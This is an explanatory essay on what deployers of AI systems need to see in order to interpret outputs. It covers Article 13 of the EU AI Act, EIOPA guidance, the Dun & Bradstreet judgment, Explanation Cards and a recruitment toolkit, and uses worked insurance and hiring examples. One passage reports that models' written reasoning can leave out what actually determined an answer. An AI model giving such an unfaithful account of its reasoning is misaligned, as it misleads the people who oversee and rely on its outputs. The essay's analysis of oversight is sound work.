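# How much of an AI system's reasoning, disagreement and evidence a deployer needs to see

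## What a deployer sees and what "enough" can mean

Organisations use AI systems to rank job applicants, suggest diagnoses, assess loans and answer questions about contracts. A system's *output* is the answer, score, recommendation, decision or report it delivers for use. Someone in the organisation must accept, correct or set aside that output. How much else that person needs to see is a practical question and, in the European Union, partly a legal one. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Proposals range from showing the model's written reasoning to showing only a record of how often the system has been right.

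The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the Act's definitions, distinguishes providers from deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer*, such as a hospital, bank or public agency, uses the system under its own authority. EU law requires the provider of a high-risk system to give the deployer *instructions for use*. The person affected is the patient, applicant or policyholder whom the decision concerns.

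The deployer has the most awkward position of these parties because it answers for the use of a system it did not build. The provider knows the system but usually not the individual case, while the person affected knows only the case. EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which the EU's insurance authority addressed to national supervisors, states that insurers are "ultimately responsible" for the AI systems they use, whoever developed them. It says they should get adequate information from suppliers about the systems' capabilities, limitations, and training and testing data. If a supplier's intellectual property prevents this, EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits and the insurer's own testing. Many insurers are in this position. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), with responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries, found that nearly two-thirds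 already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. When announcing the results, EIOPA (2026) noted that insurers rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on pre-trained models.

### An insurer and its assistant

Take an invented insurer. A homeowner claims for a kitchen floor after water from a pipe behind the dishwasher ruined it. The insurer's assistant, which runs on another company's language model, processes the claim file and the policy and returns one sentence: "this claim is not covered". A claims handler has to decide whether to send the refusal. (Within insurance, the use that EIOPA singles out as high-risk under the AI Act is risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so Article 13 would probably not reach this assistant. Insurance law still would.)

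A language model is a very large arithmetical function with parameters, often billions of numbers, that training has adjusted until the function predicts text well. The software splits the claim file, the policy and the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers of calculation. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, so "this", "claim", "is" and "not" appear one at a time. Many models first write out some working in the same way, and that text becomes part of the input for the answer. Whatever acted as the reason for refusing the claim is spread across many intermediate numbers, most of which also serve other purposes, and the computer never stores it as a line reading "refuse, because of the seepage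 exclusion".

Researchers have methods for probing those numbers, but *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them need direct access to the numbers. An *open-weight model* allows this because anyone can download and inspect its parameters. Customers can reach a *closed model* only through its provider's service, so they don't have that access. Even full access would not solve the handler's problem. The finding might be that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", to use the paper's example, and nobody can settle a claim with that.

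### Four things the insurer might see

The insurer can't inspect the computation itself, so it has to rely on other evidence. One source is the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working towards its answer. Suppose the model writes that the customer noticed a musty smell in March, so the damage was gradual, and that clause 4.2 excludes gradual seepage, so the claim isn't covered. The handler can compare each step with the file. She may find that the musty smell comes from another customer's misfiled letter, a mistake she might otherwise have missed. But the trace is more text from the same model, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer. Some providers show only a *reasoning summary*, a shorter text made from the trace, which is one step further from the computation.

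A citation to clause 4.2 is useful in a different way, because the handler can check it by reading the policy, without knowing anything about the model. She is checking *citation support*, meaning whether the cited source states or implies the claim attached to it. She might find that the clause excludes seepage only after fourteen days, or that it belongs to an older edition of the policy. But reading clause 4.2 will not show her a clause that the assistant failed to cite, such as an add-on the homeowner bought that restores cover for hidden pipes.

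The insurer could also put the same file to a second model. If that model answers "covered", at least one of them is wrong, and the handler has a reason to spend longer on the file, though she does not know which answer to believe. Agreement is harder to interpret. If each model errs on 10% of such yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent, both err on 1% of claims and both are right on 81%, so an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If they instead err on exactly the same claims, they always agree, and the agreed answer is wrong 10% of the time, so the second model adds nothing. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that different models make on the same questions, often with the same wrong answer, and the insurer cannot tell from a single claim how strong the correlation is.

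Finally, there is the system's past error rate. Suppose reviewers re-examined 1,000 earlier refusals and found 40 of them wrong. The insurer can use that 4% to decide how much checking to pay for, but not to judge this particular floor. The rate can also depend on which refusals the reviewers chose to check. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the commentator's newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, describes a real example. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth concerns a tool that predicts how many days of care a patient should need, and many people have repeated that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients ever appealed. Out of 100,000 patients with denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Suppose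 every reversal corrected an error. The error rate would then be 0.18% if all the other denials were correct, or 90% if they were wrong as often as the appealed ones. The appeals alone cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

### The system as a whole and the single output

An error rate describes the system as a whole, so it stays the same whichever claim is on the screen. The same is true of the system's intended purpose, its known weaknesses and the other information that belongs in instructions for use. The trace, the cited clause and the second model's answer each concern a single output.

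In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) make a closely related distinction between knowing how a system is built and seeing what happened in a particular run. They compare the first to a manual in a drawer and the second to a wall of live gauges. Their example is a recruitment tool they assessed before a municipality integrated it. The tool normally scored candidates' answers automatically but sent some to outsourced human scorers, and the interface did not show which. Human scorers read each answer in light of the earlier ones, while the automatic scoring treated each answer separately, so two identical scores could mean different things. A recruiter who had read a manual describing both methods still could not have known which one produced a given score.

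Interpreting a single trace also depends on facts about the system. A handler who reads one persuasive trace does not know how often equally persuasive traces accompany wrong answers. Someone has to have counted this over many claims.

### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Laws and papers use "transparency" and related terms inconsistently. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that the Act treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as interchangeable, and they propose separate definitions. Yet they define transparency in two ways, first as whether people without technical training can access and understand a system's internal mechanisms, and then as all the methods by which the system conveys the meaning of its results. Brännström and colleagues treat transparency as a relation rather than a property of the system.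 In their account, a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the extent that its structure can settle the questions that the role legitimately raises.

Transparency is how much a person can find out about a system and its outputs. Interpretability is how far a person can follow the way a model gets from input to output. An explanation is an account of why an output came about, and it can be false. A system can easily have one of these without the others. A provider might publish its test results, its training data and every parameter, and so be very transparent about a model that nobody can interpret. An assistant might attach a fluent explanation to each refusal while the insurer has neither transparency nor interpretability. In Article 13, to "interpret an output" is to work out what the answer means and how far to rely on it, which is different from interpretability as defined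 here.

### Three tests

Whether a deployer sees enough depends on the amount and quality of what it sees and on what it has to do next. This gives three tests: faithfulness, error-finding and duty.

An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually determined the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this among its questions for providers of hiring software: does the information shown "accurately reflect the algorithmic process that generated the output"? A reasoning trace can be unfaithful, since experimenters have found models omitting from their written reasoning things that changed the answer. A policy clause or an error rate doesn't describe the model's inner workings, so the test for these is ordinary accuracy. The clause must exist and mean what the assistant took it to mean, and the rate must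 have been measured on a fair sample.

Faithful information can still mislead. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her and explains that it would have approved her with a balance of $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Even if the explanation is correct about the bank's model, her plan may fail because the model might treat a 34-year-old differently. Günther and colleagues want providers to attach a card to each explanation that states what readers may and may not conclude from it. They leave testing whether such cards reduce misreadings to future user studies.

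The error-finding test is about people. Can the deployer's staff, with the time and training they have, use what they see to tell wrong outputs from right ones? Orgad and colleagues treat this as separate from faithfulness, since an explanation can reflect a model accurately and still be unusable, and they want researchers to judge explanations by whether human decisions improve. That usually takes experiments with people, and they note earlier evidence that explanations do not reliably help. There are two ways to fail. *Overreliance* is accepting an output that is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting one that is right. Suppose that 8 of 100 refusals by the assistant are wrong and that a handler, reading the traces, overturns 12, of which 6 were wrong and 6 were right. She has caught three-quarters of the errors, which sounds impressive. But 2 wrong refusals remain and she has added 6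 wrong approvals, so the insurer still makes 8 mistakes per hundred, exactly as if nobody had looked. (Whether it should prefer the new mistakes to the old ones is another matter. The homeowners presumably would.)

The duty test depends on what the deployer owes and to whom. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations, applies a test of this kind when it calls for information sufficient for "meaningful review, justification, or contestation". The insurer's duties require different information. Management mostly needs error rates to decide how closely handlers should check refusals. A handler who wants to override one refusal needs something specific to set against it, such as the add-on for hidden pipes. EIOPA also expects an insurer to be able to give supervisors and auditors a comprehensive account of how the system functions. A customer who asks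 should get a simple, non-technical explanation of how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

The source of those reasons depends on who decided. If the handler reads the policy and the file and decides to refuse the claim herself, she can honestly give the clause and the facts as her reasons, whatever went on inside the model. If the insurer lets the assistant refuse claims unattended, there is no human judgement to report, and an explanation of the refusal is only as faithful as the system's own account. EIOPA accepts that nobody can comprehensively explain some text-processing systems. Where no suitable alternative exists, it allows other safeguards, including human oversight, to compensate, but oversight helps only if the overseers can find errors.

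In the recruitment case, Brännström and colleagues examined how well staff could answer their questions under different ways the municipality might use the tool. One of the hiring manager's questions was "Can I take responsibility for this decision, given how it was reached?" They judged that the manager could answer it with the lightest use of the tool. If the selection meeting started from the tool's ranking, the manager could see only enough of the individual case to answer it partly. If the ranking alone cut the list, the manager could not answer it for the candidates removed, because no human assessor had looked at them. These are the researchers' assessments of one organisation's process rather than measurements, but the tool was the same in all three arrangements.

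## Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act

Article 13 comes closer than any other European rule to specifying what a deployer must see. It places obligations on providers of high-risk AI systems for the benefit of deployers. It applies from December 2027 at the earliest. Its wording leaves room for disagreement about whether a system has to explain its outputs at all.

### What a provider must supply

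The European Commission's *Article 13* page carries the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design and develop systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The degree of transparency required depends on the obligations that Section 3 of the same chapter places on providers and deployers. Paragraph 2 requires instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers. Paragraph 3 lists the minimum contents of those instructions, and some items are conditional.

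| Provision | What the instructions must contain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 13(3)(b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, with its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | None |
| 13(3)(b)(iv) | The system's technical means of providing information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" |
| 13(3)(b)(v) | Performance for specific people or groups | "when appropriate" |
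| 13(3)(b)(vii) | Information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately | "where applicable" |
| 13(3)(d) | Human oversight measures, including technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs | None |
| 13(3)(f) | Mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | "where relevant" |

Suppose the insurer in the flooded-kitchen example also sells life insurance and buys a system to price it, a use that does count as high-risk. A 44-year-old applies, the system returns a risk score of 71 out of 100, and an underwriter has to decide whether to charge her more. Under (ii) and (vii), the underwriter might read in the instructions that 12% of test applicants with scores between 70 and 75 died within the policy term, against 5% of all applicants, and that the score is less reliable for people with short medical records. This explains what a score of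 71 means, but it is the same for every applicant who scored 71. The underwriter couldn't learn from it that this applicant's score is high because someone typed another patient's diagnosis into her file. To discover that, the underwriter would need to see what in the application raised the score, and only (iv) covers that kind of information.

The logs in (f) are automatic records of events. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard on logging, includes among these events changes in input data, prediction accuracy and security status. It lists monitoring by deployers as one purpose of logging, but its definition of traceability concerns whether an authority or the provider can verify that the system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. A log could show the insurer that the system scored 300 applications with an outdated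 table, but it need not contain a reason for any of the scores.

### The effect of "where applicable"

Under (iv), a provider must describe any explanation features its system has. If the system has none, the provider can leave the item out without breaching (iv). This alone does not show that explanations are optional.

The phrase "where applicable" also appears in 13(3)(a), which requires the instructions to name the provider's authorised representative in the EU. A provider based in Germany doesn't need a representative. A provider based outside the EU must appoint one under Article 22, and leaving the name out of its instructions would not remove that duty. If (iv) works the same way, some high-risk systems may lawfully have no explanation features, and which ones depends on paragraph 1.

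The condition in (vii) confirms that "where applicable" can't be a general exemption. If it were, a provider could withhold the information deployers need to interpret an output, even though paragraph 1 requires that they be able to interpret it. The condition more plausibly covers outputs that deployers can interpret without guidance. An example might be the marks from an exam-marking system that uses the school's own published scale.

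### Two readings of the duty

On the explanation reading of Article 13, a high-risk system must offer explanations of its outputs. The strongest support for this reading is the article's structure. Paragraph 1 imposes a design duty and paragraph 2 separately requires instructions, so paragraph 1 would add nothing if good instructions always satisfied both. Item (d) also presupposes technical measures to help deployers interpret outputs. The Act's purpose supports the same reading. The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the Act partly on the ground that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision unfairly disadvantaged someone.

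Under the documentation reading, instructions and oversight measures suffice where a system can't explain itself. Its supporters, too, can cite the Commission's observation, since the legislators knew that many systems cannot give reasons and did not ban them from high-risk uses. Paragraph 1 uses the word "interpret", while "explain" appears only in (iv), with a condition attached, and lawyers normally presume that different words have different meanings. Recital 72, part of the Act's non-binding preamble, concerns whether deployers can evaluate a system's functionality and understand how it works and what its strengths and limitations are, all of which is knowledge about the system as a whole. In the legal analysis accompanying their proposal for Explanation Cards, Günther and colleagues also see the deployer's understanding of capabilities and limitations as the focus of Article 13, though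 they count usable explanations among its aims.

The text doesn't support a duty to explain every output of every high-risk system, because (iv) would then always apply and its condition would be pointless. But the documentation reading also goes too far, because nothing in Article 13 excuses a provider on the ground that its system cannot explain its output. Paragraph 1 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. If a score, a manual and a sensible oversight procedure achieve that result, the provider has done enough, but if they don't, the missing explanation is a defect in the system.

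So the answer should vary with the use. If a system flags a possible crack in a photograph of a bridge, an engineer can check the photograph. The underwriter can't check the score of 71 against what later happens to the applicant, so without some account of where it came from, she has little to weigh it against. A provider might suggest that the insurer have a second underwriter assess a sample of applicants without seeing their scores. That would be a useful safeguard, and EIOPA's approach to opaque systems might well allow it, but the second underwriter would be assessing the applicants afresh rather than interpreting the system's output.

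### What deployers have to do with the information

Paragraph 1 ties transparency to the obligations in Section 3, so those obligations help determine how much transparency is enough. The main one for deployers is Article 26. The insurer must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system operates, and retain the logs it controls for at least six months. Much of this requires only system-level information. For example, to notice that accuracy has fallen, the insurer needs to know what accuracy the provider expected.

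Article 27, also in Section 3, requires certain deployers, including insurers that price life or health cover with AI, to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it. These deployers will need the provider's account of foreseeable risks, which Article 13(3)(b)(iii) requires unconditionally.

Oversight is more demanding. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output), interpret outputs correctly, and disregard or reverse them. An underwriter who may reverse a score can't meaningfully use that power without grounds for doing so. But Article 14 does not require explanations. It refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", without guaranteeing that any will exist.

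An assessor could easily certify this kind of oversight without learning whether it works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks. Seven cover human agency and oversight, including whether an operator can take control at any time and whether tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The paper classifies all seven as controls, its term for safeguards such as governance and documentation, and none as an empirical test. An insurer could therefore pass all seven even if its underwriters had never caught a wrong score.

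Article 86 gives the applicant her own right to demand from the insurer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If the underwriter simply adopted the score, the explanation "the system rated you 71" describes the system's role well enough but leaves out almost all of the main elements of the decision.

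The right to an explanation in Article 86 falls under remedies in the Act's chapter on monitoring and enforcement, not under Section 3. A provider could therefore argue that Article 13 requires it to give the insurer enough information to oversee the system, but not enough to explain a decision to a customer. The insurer would still owe the customer that explanation, so it would benefit from specifying in the purchase contract what information the provider must supply.

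### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the AI Act, already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made without human involvement. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as insufficiently creditworthy. She wanted to know how the agency had reached that rating, and the agency invoked trade secrecy.

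The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The Court thought it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result.

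The words "actually applied" bring the GDPR right close to a requirement that explanations be faithful. An explanation that misstated how the agency had used the data would not satisfy that right, even if the customer understood it clearly.

The Court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access as a general rule.

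The judgment concerns what a person can demand from whoever controls her data, so it does not interpret Article 13. The GDPR right also covers a narrower set of decisions than Article 86 does. The judgment may still influence how courts understand a "meaningful" explanation under the AI Act. It also makes the insurer's dependence on its provider more of a problem, because the insurer can't give a court information it never received. If the provider built the system on another company's model, the provider may not have that information either.

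### Explanation Cards

Computer scientists call an explanation of what would have changed a result a counterfactual explanation. The loan applicant received one when she was told that the bank would have approved her with $14,000. Günther and colleagues designed Explanation Cards to prevent misreadings like hers.

In their formal account, a model gives each applicant *x* a score *f*(*x*) and approves the loan if the score reaches a threshold *t*. A counterfactual is a single nearby point whose score reaches *t*, and it doesn't show how the model treats the points around it. They call it stable if the model approves everyone in some box around it, where a box sets a lower and an upper limit for each feature. They also call it stable if the model refuses everyone in a box around the original applicant and the same change would get each of them approved. They prove that a counterfactual with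 either kind of stability is informative about how the model behaves, in a precise mathematical sense, and that one with neither is uninformative. The box may still be tiny, so the card has to state its size.

One card, built from a German credit dataset with amounts in Deutschmarks, advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and raise her savings to 100 DM. The advice remains valid as long as she keeps more than that in savings and does not open a checking account. Her housing makes no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The counterfactual alone would not include these conditions.

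Another card is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease, who could be a deployer under the Act. It concerns SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction into a baseline and a contribution from each feature. In the card's example, the patient is 43 and age contributes −0.22. If, to use invented figures, the baseline were 0.40, chest pain during exercise contributed +0.35 and everything else contributed −0.03, the prediction would be 0.50. A standard chart shows that age contributes about zero for patients aged 53. The contribution of chest pain can also change with age, so a doctor who considered only the change from −0.22 to 0 might wrongly conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. If the contribution of chest pain fell to +0.05, the prediction would drop to 0.42.

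To guard against this, the card takes the 50 most similar patients, recalculates each prediction at different ages and marks the largest and smallest changes. The doctor can read the chart roughly as she would expect to if the band between them is narrow, but a wide band means the chart is a poor guide to how the prediction changes with age. This warning is useful in itself, because showing explanations without one may leave deployers worse at interpreting a system's outputs than showing no explanations.

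Günther and colleagues claim only that the cards could help providers meet Article 13. The cards improve explanations that a system already produces, but they don't determine whether it has to produce any. They were designed for tabular data, where each person is a row of features such as age and income, and making a card requires extra calculations on the model. An assistant that reads letters and policy documents doesn't work from rows like these, so there is no obvious way to apply the method to it.

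### Which systems, and from when

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the core requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* guide. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

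Most AI systems fall outside Article 13 because they are not high-risk, and the insurer's claims assistant is probably one of them. A customer-service chatbot usually comes only under Article 50, which requires that people know they are dealing with AI. The two articles are easy to confuse because both concern "transparency". The Commission's transparency guidelines of November 2026 cover only Article 50, as the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) makes clear, and they do not settle what a deployer must be able to interpret.

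Some systems are exempt even though their field of use is on the list. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Cars and aircraft largely follow their own safety laws. Article 111 exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. An insurer could therefore keep using an older pricing system for years without the information that Article 13 would require for a new one.

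For systems that are covered, much of the detail will come from European standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published its reference. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists the three most relevant standards, on logging, transparency and human oversight, as still under development. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027, only six months before the first deadline. DIN, the German standards body, published the oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents includes support for interpreting outputs, training material for overseers and testing for automation bias. If the final version requires testing for automation bias, it would address a weakness that Buscemi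 and colleagues' seven checks do not.

The Commission must also issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* page. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the Commission's plans for 2026. So far the Commission has published a draft on the preliminary question of which systems count as high-risk. It did so on 19 May 2026, more than three months late according to Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. In November the Commission followed this with a draft questionnaire for the Article 27 assessment, which it announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

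By early December 2026, the European Commission did not appear to have published its guidelines on the requirements themselves, where one would expect it to explain how to read "where applicable". Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that the Commission's guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so even that explanation would not be final.

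## A recruitment system built on a closed language model

Until the Commission's guidance is available, companies that build high-risk systems have to work out for themselves what Article 13 requires. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, which Clara Punzi and colleagues published in November 2026, attempts this for hiring software. The researchers come from three universities in Pisa and from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, whose developers and compliance staff helped write the questions. They chose a hard case, in which the builder uses another company's language model without training it further. The system is a generic design rather than a product in use.

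According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, such a system is still high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision, because human involvement does not affect a system's status. The draft also treats connected AI systems as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

### From CV to shortlist

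Suppose Amina applies to a bank for a job as a payroll analyst. Her CV is a two-column PDF. Punzi and colleagues divide what happens next into five stages.

In the first stage, parsing, the software sends the text of the CV to the model, which returns it as fields such as employers, dates, qualifications and skills. This is hard because candidates write and lay out their CVs in so many ways. The second stage, representation learning, turns Amina's profile and the job description into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings.

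The third step is scoring, and Amina gets 62 out of 100. A common method is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two vectors number by number, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. If Amina's vector were (3, 4) and the job's were (4, 3), the sum would be 12 + 12 = 24, each length would be 5, and the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single one represents anything like "payroll experience". The builder can instead have the language model recommend a score directly.

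In the fourth stage, the software ranks the candidates and produces a shortlist, which in this example starts at a score of 70. In the fifth, a recruiter makes the final decision and may never open Amina's CV. Some newer designs combine parsing, representation and scoring in a single request to the model. The builder then has no intermediate fields to check unless it requests them from the model.

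| | Model supplier | System builder | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's CV | The text the builder sends | The whole file | The whole file |
| Parsed fields | What the model returned | All of them | Only if the builder displays them |
| The model's calculation | Every number in it | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the supplier trained the model | Everything | An outline | Whatever the builder passes on |
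| Prompt and shortlist threshold | The prompt | Both | Whatever the builder passes on |
| Test results | Its own tests of the model | Its own tests of the system | Those in the instructions for use |
| How well hired candidates perform | Nothing | Only what the deployer reports | Potentially everything |

Secrecy about the model explains only some of the gaps in the recruiter's column. The builder already has the parsed fields and could show them next to the score right away. In an example from Punzi and colleagues, the builder is a bank and the deployer is a human resources department, so a single company might even hold both roles.

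### What the toolkit would have the builder show

Punzi and colleagues break Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and Annex IV on technical documentation, into 94 checklist items. Each item has between 1 and 22 guiding questions, 488 in total. The builder is supposed to satisfy every item and answer the questions with evidence such as test reports.

The Article 13 part has 57 numbered questions, and many are specific. One is whether the instructions for use state which alphabets and document layouts the system can handle. Another is what a recruiter should do with a CV from someone in a group that nobody tested the system on. A third is how the recruiter finds out that the difference between two candidates' scores is not statistically significant. The builder also has to explain how it checks that recruiters interpret scores correctly, for instance through surveys or by comparing versions of the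 screen that show different amounts of information.

The toolkit's approach to explanations is a sensible middle course between the two readings of Article 13. If a builder's instructions describe no explanation features, the builder has to say why such features are not applicable and how their absence is likely to affect human oversight. If the system does offer explanations, the builder has to say how it verified that they are faithful. The Article 14 questions include a warning that explanations generated by a third-party model may be unreliable. The Annex IV questions call for tests or drills showing that overseers can detect anomalies, and for evidence that measures against automation bias are effective.

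For Amina, these questions suggest a fairly modest screen. The recruiter would see the score with its margin of error, the fields the system extracted, a warning if the CV fell outside the range the builder tested, and an explanation only if somebody had checked that it was accurate. The builder could supply most of this from its own tests. Only checking the explanations depends heavily on access to the model.

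But the toolkit sets no pass marks. One question asks how the builder defines "a sufficient and appropriate degree of transparency", so the builder still has to decide how much is enough. There is also no evidence yet that answering the 488 questions produces a better system or a better-informed recruiter. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies in real recruitment to future work. They also want to involve job applicants and civil society organisations, who did not help write the questions.

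### Changing the CV and watching the score

A builder can learn a good deal about a closed model by removing or altering parts of a CV and scoring it again. Computer scientists call removing parts an ablation test, and Punzi and colleagues list it among the evidence a builder could produce without access to the model's internals. A recruiter who can upload CVs freely could run a rough version too.

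Suppose the model scores candidates directly and its scores vary a little when it receives the same text twice. The builder therefore runs each version of Amina's CV ten times and averages the scores. The figures are invented.

| Version of the CV | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (single runs between 60 and 64) | 62 | |
| Same words in one column | 75 | +13 |
| Payroll certificate removed | 60 | −2 |
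| Payroll software removed | 59 | −3 |
| Certificate and software both removed | 41 | −21 |
| First name changed to Anna | 62 | 0 |

The layout result is the most useful. Column layout has nothing to do with payroll, so the builder checks the parsed fields and finds that a five-year job from the left-hand column is missing. Restoring that job puts Amina on the shortlist. A recruiter running the same test would see the 13-point difference but, without the parsed fields, would have to guess the cause.

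The next three rows show how such a test can mislead. Either the certificate or the software is nearly enough by itself, so removing one barely changes the score, which falls sharply only when both are removed. A report based on deleting one item at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that payroll skills have little effect on the score. A CV with 20 removable items has just over a million (2²⁰) possible combinations, so the builder can't try them all and has to guess which ones matter. An edit can also change more than one thing, as when deleting a job leaves a gap in the dates.

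The unchanged score for "Anna" is weak evidence that the system treats names fairly, because the variation between runs could hide a small bias. To detect one, the builder would need to test many CVs. Suppose the system scores 500 CVs under two sets of names, and the second set averages 1.5 points lower, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the differences. The standard error is 6/√500, or about 0.27, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. A bias that small could still push a candidate who would otherwise have scored 71 off the shortlist.

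These tests measure what the system does, so they don't depend on the model's own explanation. If the builder runs them properly, the recruiter can rely on a finding such as "this CV scores 13 points higher in one column". But the finding holds only for that CV, that prompt and that version of the model. It doesn't show how the model weighed Amina's experience against her qualifications, or why the result was 75 rather than 85.

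Some methods need open weights. With the parameters, a builder can examine the calculations between input and output. It can also calculate how much the score would move if each number representing a word changed very slightly, and use this to estimate how much each word contributed. The study marks this kind of feature attribution as evidence available for open models. It gives the same label to benchmark results and to tests that detect changes after a model update, which seems too strict. A builder can send a closed model the same 200 CVs every week and compare the scores, and has more reason to do so than with an open model because the supplier may change the model without the builder's involvement.

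Open weights might not have helped Amina much. If the builder had applied attribution to the scoring stage, it would have learned how much each word in the parsed profile contributed to her score, but the missing job was no longer in that profile.

### What the supplier has to tell the builder

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act, the supplier of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can serve many different tasks, must give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents: intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence, the technical means of integration, and the type, origin and curation of the training data. The list doesn't include test results, so a builder could receive every item without learning how often the model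 omits a job when reading a two-column CV.

Annex XI requires more information, but only for the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these models) and national authorities. Punzi and colleagues mention a detailed specification of the model and its training process, with the reasons for the main design choices. They argue that this information would help builders take the measures that the high-risk rules require. It probably would help them judge, for example, whether the supplier designed the model with this sort of task in mind, but an account of the training process would not explain why Amina got 62.

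The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), which suppliers may sign voluntarily, largely keeps the division between the two annexes. Its documentation form has tick-boxes showing who may receive each item. The AI Office can get the exact number of parameters, while builders get a range, such as 100 to 500 billion. The main steps of training and the reasons for key choices are for authorities only. (A few practical items, such as the required hardware and software, are for builders only.)

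The authorities receive their items only on request. They may ask, among other reasons, to assess a high-risk system whose builder did not make the underlying model. An authority could therefore judge the recruitment system using information about the model that the builder has never seen. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers over model suppliers since 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data. The article mentions no requests about the documentation that builders receive.

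Under the Code, builders can ask for additional information that they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act. Signatories commit to providing it, normally within 14 days, but the commitment is subject to intellectual property rights and trade secrets, so a supplier can still refuse some of the most important requests.

Article 25(4) is meant to fill the remaining gap by requiring the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the builder needs to comply. According to the text reproduced on myctrl.tools, the AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, free of charge. It had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote, and no terms appeared to be available by early December 2026. The European Commission's guidelines on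 responsibilities along the value chain, planned for 2026, did not appear to be out either.

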